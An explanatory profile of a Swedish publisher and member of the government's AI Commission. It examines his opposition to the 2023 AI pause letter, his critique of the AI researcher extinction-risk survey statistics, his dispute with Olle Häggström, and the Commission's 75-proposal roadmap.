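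When The Strategy Story asked Sundin about his mistakes, he said he had been too pessimistic. The previous November he had doubted that enough of the people who clicked on Warp's advertisements would become paying members, so he held back on advertising until the results improved. The results were better than he had expected, and he believed that spending more would have brought in more members in January and February.

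Yet by Sundin's own account, Warp had come close to closing in early 2024. This makes his earlier caution look more reasonable, because a publication with small reserves can lose more from a failed advertising campaign than from a few months of slower growth.

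## The government's AI Commission and his part in Sweden's AI debate

The Swedish government appointed Sundin to its AI Commission in December 2023, a few months before Warp nearly closed. He had spent much of that year arguing that people were too afraid of AI.

### The pause letter

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit co-founded by the Swedish-born physicist Max Tegmark, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Almost two thousand researchers and well-known people in the technology industry backed the letter, according to GU Journal, the University of Gothenburg's magazine. One of them was Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology. He told the magazine that a pause was not enough,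 but that he wanted to give legislation a chance to catch up.

Sundin wrote a reply opposing the pause. A year later he wrote *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* for the Australian online magazine Quillette. According to its subheading, a disaster need not happen just because people can imagine it. He had taken a similar position on bitcoin and self-driving cars, worrying more about politicians reacting too fast than about the technology itself.

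### Amateurs with AI

Sundin wanted people to learn to use AI instead of pausing it. In *The Centaur's Edge* he argues that amateurs skilled with AI can outperform experts. In chess, a centaur is a human who plays with a computer's help, and Sundin extends the word to organisations and countries. The best example for his thesis is also from chess. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against competitors who included grandmasters with computer help. The amateurs were better at getting good moves out of the machines.

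He also cites an experiment in which consultants with AI worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues ran it in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. The weaker half gained more than the stronger half, which fits Sundin's idea that AI narrows the gap between people.

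But all 758 were professionals at a highly selective firm, so the experiment did not compare amateurs with experts. The gains also came on tasks the researchers had picked because GPT-4 could do them well. On a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Amateurs would presumably find such mistakes even harder to notice.

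The later history of chess also poses a problem for the thesis, because the programs became so strong that a human partner now adds almost nothing. If the same happens in other work, being good with AI will be an advantage only while people can still improve on what the AI does alone.

### Did half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk?

Arguing that people should learn to use AI does not address the concern of those who wanted a pause because they thought AI might kill everyone. If AI would save two million lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to one million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. An opponent of the pause therefore has to argue that the risk is tiny or that waiting would hardly reduce it. The second argument is serious, because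 laboratories that ignored the pause could have used the time to catch up. In 2023, however, Sundin challenged the most popular piece of evidence that the risk was large.

That evidence was a claim, made by Tegmark in *Time*, that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. The technology critic Tristan Harris built a popular talk around the same figure, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari used it in *The New York Times*. It came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17 percent) replied.

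In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objected that only 162 people had answered the question behind the claim, and that 81 of them had put the risk at 10 percent or more. He divided 162 by 4,271 to get a response rate of 4 percent, and called it unreasonable to draw far-reaching conclusions from that.

The division is correct, but the result is not a response rate. AI Impacts put the question only to a random subset of the participants, in order to fit more questions into a short survey. Most of the 738 never saw it. Katja Grace, in *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, explains that the survey she leads has always worked this way. In the 2023 round, on average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. (She also mentions a more recent survey of AI researchers, by another group, that really did have a response rate of 4 percent.)

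Asking a random subset makes a result less precise but does not tilt it. For a share near one half, the standard error in percentage points is 50 divided by the square root of the number of answers:

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{162}} \approx 3.9$$

Doubling this gives the usual 95 percent margin of about 8 points. If chance were the only source of error, the true share would probably lie between 42 and 58 percent.

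Apart from chance, the result could be off because the 83 percent of researchers who did not reply may think differently from those who did. Half of the 17 percent who replied put the risk at 10 percent or higher, which is about 9 percent of everyone invited. The true share would be 9 percent if all the others had put the risk below 10 percent, and 91 percent if they had all put it at 10 percent or higher. Neither extreme is plausible, but the standard error can't be used to work out where between them the true share lies. Sundin was right to worry about who had answered, but he used the wrong number to support his point.

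His criticism of how people had used the survey was better founded. Harari had cited over 700 academics, but that was the number who took part in the survey, not the number who answered this question. AI Impacts had asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but Tegmark and Harris mentioned only extinction. Grace concedes that this kind of shortening can mislead. By the time it appeared in GU Journal, the claim had become that half of all AI researchers put the risk at "approximately ten percent".

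Sundin also pointed out that Tegmark and the others had picked the question with the higher median answer. A second group of 149 people had received a broader question, about AI advances in general rather than only humans losing control of AI, and their median was 5 percent. It should have been at least as high as the first group's, since the broader risk includes the narrower one. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was noise, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one.

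He preferred a third question, answered by 559 people, that covered both good and bad outcomes. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and 14 percent to an "extremely bad" one, such as extinction. Sundin joked that people who took the survey seriously could just as well announce that researchers saw a 50 percent chance of paradise. He did not mention that 48 percent of respondents to this question gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, as AI Impacts reported. That is almost the same share as the one he was disputing, from more than three times as many people. Although "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction, this result suggests his headline "No" was too strong.

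### The larger survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 with researchers from six publication venues instead of two. This time 2,778 people took part, 15 percent of those invited. The extra answers barely moved the medians:

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
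| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% |

Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "Half of AI researchers" describes the top of that range, and "more than a third" would be safer. The odd gap between the first two questions also appeared in a much larger sample, so it is probably due to the wording. That supports Sundin's complaint about picking one question.

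The new survey also gave some support to his optimism. Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, a risk nobody would accept from a bridge or a medicine.

Who chose to reply could still bias the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect doom. If many others declined for the same reason, the results are too gloomy. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that only about 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering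 any. Participants who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so that figure cannot have come just from people who were already worried. This is good evidence against a large bias, though it is weaker evidence about people who never opened the invitation.

The percentages are harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether the researchers first showed them examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may give steadier estimates, but a median of 5 percent is still not a measurement. People also don't necessarily worry most about the worst thing they can imagine. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked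 researchers about their concerns in their own words, and extinction was not in the top ten.

Sundin also had a more basic objection, which applies to any survey on the subject. Harris and others liked to ask who would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10 percent risk of a crash. Sundin replied that in 2023 there was no plane, or even a drawing of one, so asking AI researchers about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a fair reason for caution about the numbers, but it is equally a reason to doubt confident predictions that things will go well. The Wright brothers would have been wrong to conclude that large aircraft could not crash. Sundin accepted that the survey was one piece of evidence among many and that people should not ignore it.

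### "Probably" or "certain doom"

The quarrel turned personal in March 2024, after Sundin published an article in Quillette. He quoted Tegmark, who had said on *Sommar*, a popular Swedish radio programme, that the AI that people were trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin wrote that there were "no ifs or buts" in this, "just the promise of certain doom".

Häggström (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, accused Sundin of lying. He accepted that the quotation was genuine and the translation fine, but objected to the comment because "probably" (Swedish *antagligen*) expresses uncertainty. He also went through the rest of the programme, where Tegmark asked, less than half a minute after the quoted words, what people could do to steer towards a more hopeful future. Tegmark later said that a superintelligence under human control could quickly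 cure all diseases and lift everyone out of poverty.

Häggström is right about what Tegmark's words meant. Tegmark was warning of what would happen if nothing changed, and a person who thinks doom is certain has no reason to campaign against it. But Sundin had a point, because "probably" means more than 50 percent, at least five times the 10 percent that Tegmark had attributed to half of the field, and a listener who heard only that passage would have come away frightened. The charge of lying is harder to prove. Sundin printed the word "probably" directly above his comment, so readers could compare the two. He left out the hopeful passages, which readers without Swedish could not easily find.

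Sundin does not seem to have answered the accusation in public. Häggström had already written a newspaper article and two blog posts about Sundin's writing in 2023, and that December the two men had a long email exchange that Häggström called tedious. They discussed, among other things, a thought experiment about the comic-book villain Lex Luthor, which Häggström thought Sundin had grossly misrepresented. He counted Sundin among the "accelerationists and AI risk deniers" and called his place on the AI Commission "a small sign of governmental dysfunction".

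### Eleven members and 75 proposals

The government appointed the Commission on 7 December 2023 to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden "in a sustainable and safe way". Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of Ericsson, chaired it. Sundin, listed as an editor-in-chief, was one of the ten other members. The others included professors, an information security specialist, IT managers from the public and private sectors, and Ulrika Lindstrand, whom Warp lists as a teacher for its youth movement. Seven senior advisers, including the heads of Ericsson and Volvo Group, assisted the Commission, as did a group of civil servants.

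The members delivered their roadmap on 26 November 2024, seven months before the deadline of 1 July 2025. The Commission explained why in a supplementary report with an impact assessment (AI-kommissionen, 2025). Sweden had fallen from 15th place in 2020 to 25th in 2024 in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, and came 57th of 83 countries for government strategy. The members thought weak political leadership was among the biggest problems, and they wanted the government to adopt the roadmap as a national strategy. Sundin had encountered such weak leadership in 2015, when the industry minister told him that a strategy for data centres was unnecessary.

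The Commission blamed the Swedish habit of leaving decisions to individual authorities and municipalities. It argued that this works badly for AI because data and computing power are more useful when many organisations share them. A small municipality cannot build good AI tools alone, and one that fears breaking the law will often do nothing. The roadmap's 75 proposals therefore ranged from electricity and computing power to research, data, security and education. The members warned that carrying out only some of the proposals would weaken the rest. A hospital, for example, gains little from powerful computers if it has no usable data.

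Its estimates of the benefits deserve some caution. In one, a consulting firm working for Google, which sells generative AI, estimated that full use of the technology could raise Sweden's yearly GDP by about 9 percent within ten years, against 2 percent if Sweden was slow to adopt it. Another, from 2020, put possible savings in the public sector at 140 billion kronor a year. AI-kommissionen acknowledges that nobody can say exactly how far its proposals match the assumptions behind these figures.

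### What Sundin wanted from it

Sundin says he had three priorities on the Commission: free AI tools for everyone, a section on what he regards as "real" risks, and proposals for schools. He considers two of them met. All eleven members and the seven advisers signed the final report, so he can claim only part of the credit for it.

Free AI for everyone follows directly from *The Centaur's Edge*. If skill with AI matters more than expertise, a country should give as many people as possible the chance to practise. At 20 dollars a month, the usual subscription price in 2024, paid accounts for all 10.6 million people in Sweden would have cost about 2.5 billion dollars a year. A state could negotiate a much lower price, and many people would never use their account. But companies already offered free versions, so taxpayers would be paying for the difference between those and the better models.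 The impact assessment has separate cost headings for five measures, including research centres and a shared AI workshop for public authorities, but none for free public tools. A Swedish committee can only make proposals, and AI-kommissionen says that several of its ideas need further investigation before the government can act on them.

By wanting a section on "real" risks, Sundin took a side in the argument with Tegmark and Häggström, who think extinction is a real risk. The impact assessment's discussion of the public covers privacy, biased algorithms, job losses and people who cannot use digital services. It also warns that citizens who know little about AI are more exposed to malicious uses of it, and it proposes public education to address both people's worries and the risks. Authorities can collect cases of these problems and try out remedies. There are no earlier cases of human extinction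 to learn from, so a committee that required them before calling the risk real would recognize it too late.

Sundin trained as a teacher and, outside Warp, is now involved in a company that builds AI tools for schools. This lets him test his ideas in classrooms, but it also gives him a commercial interest in one of the policies he pressed for on the Commission.

The debate about extinction has grown much larger since 2023. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic online after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or far higher. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, prompted the story. Later that autumn AI companies began to delay models on safety grounds. Sundin's comparison with the Wright brothers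 has aged badly, because the people who now worry about a disaster are building and testing the technology. Their odds are still guesses, as he said in 2023, but it is unclear whether he draws the same conclusion from that today.
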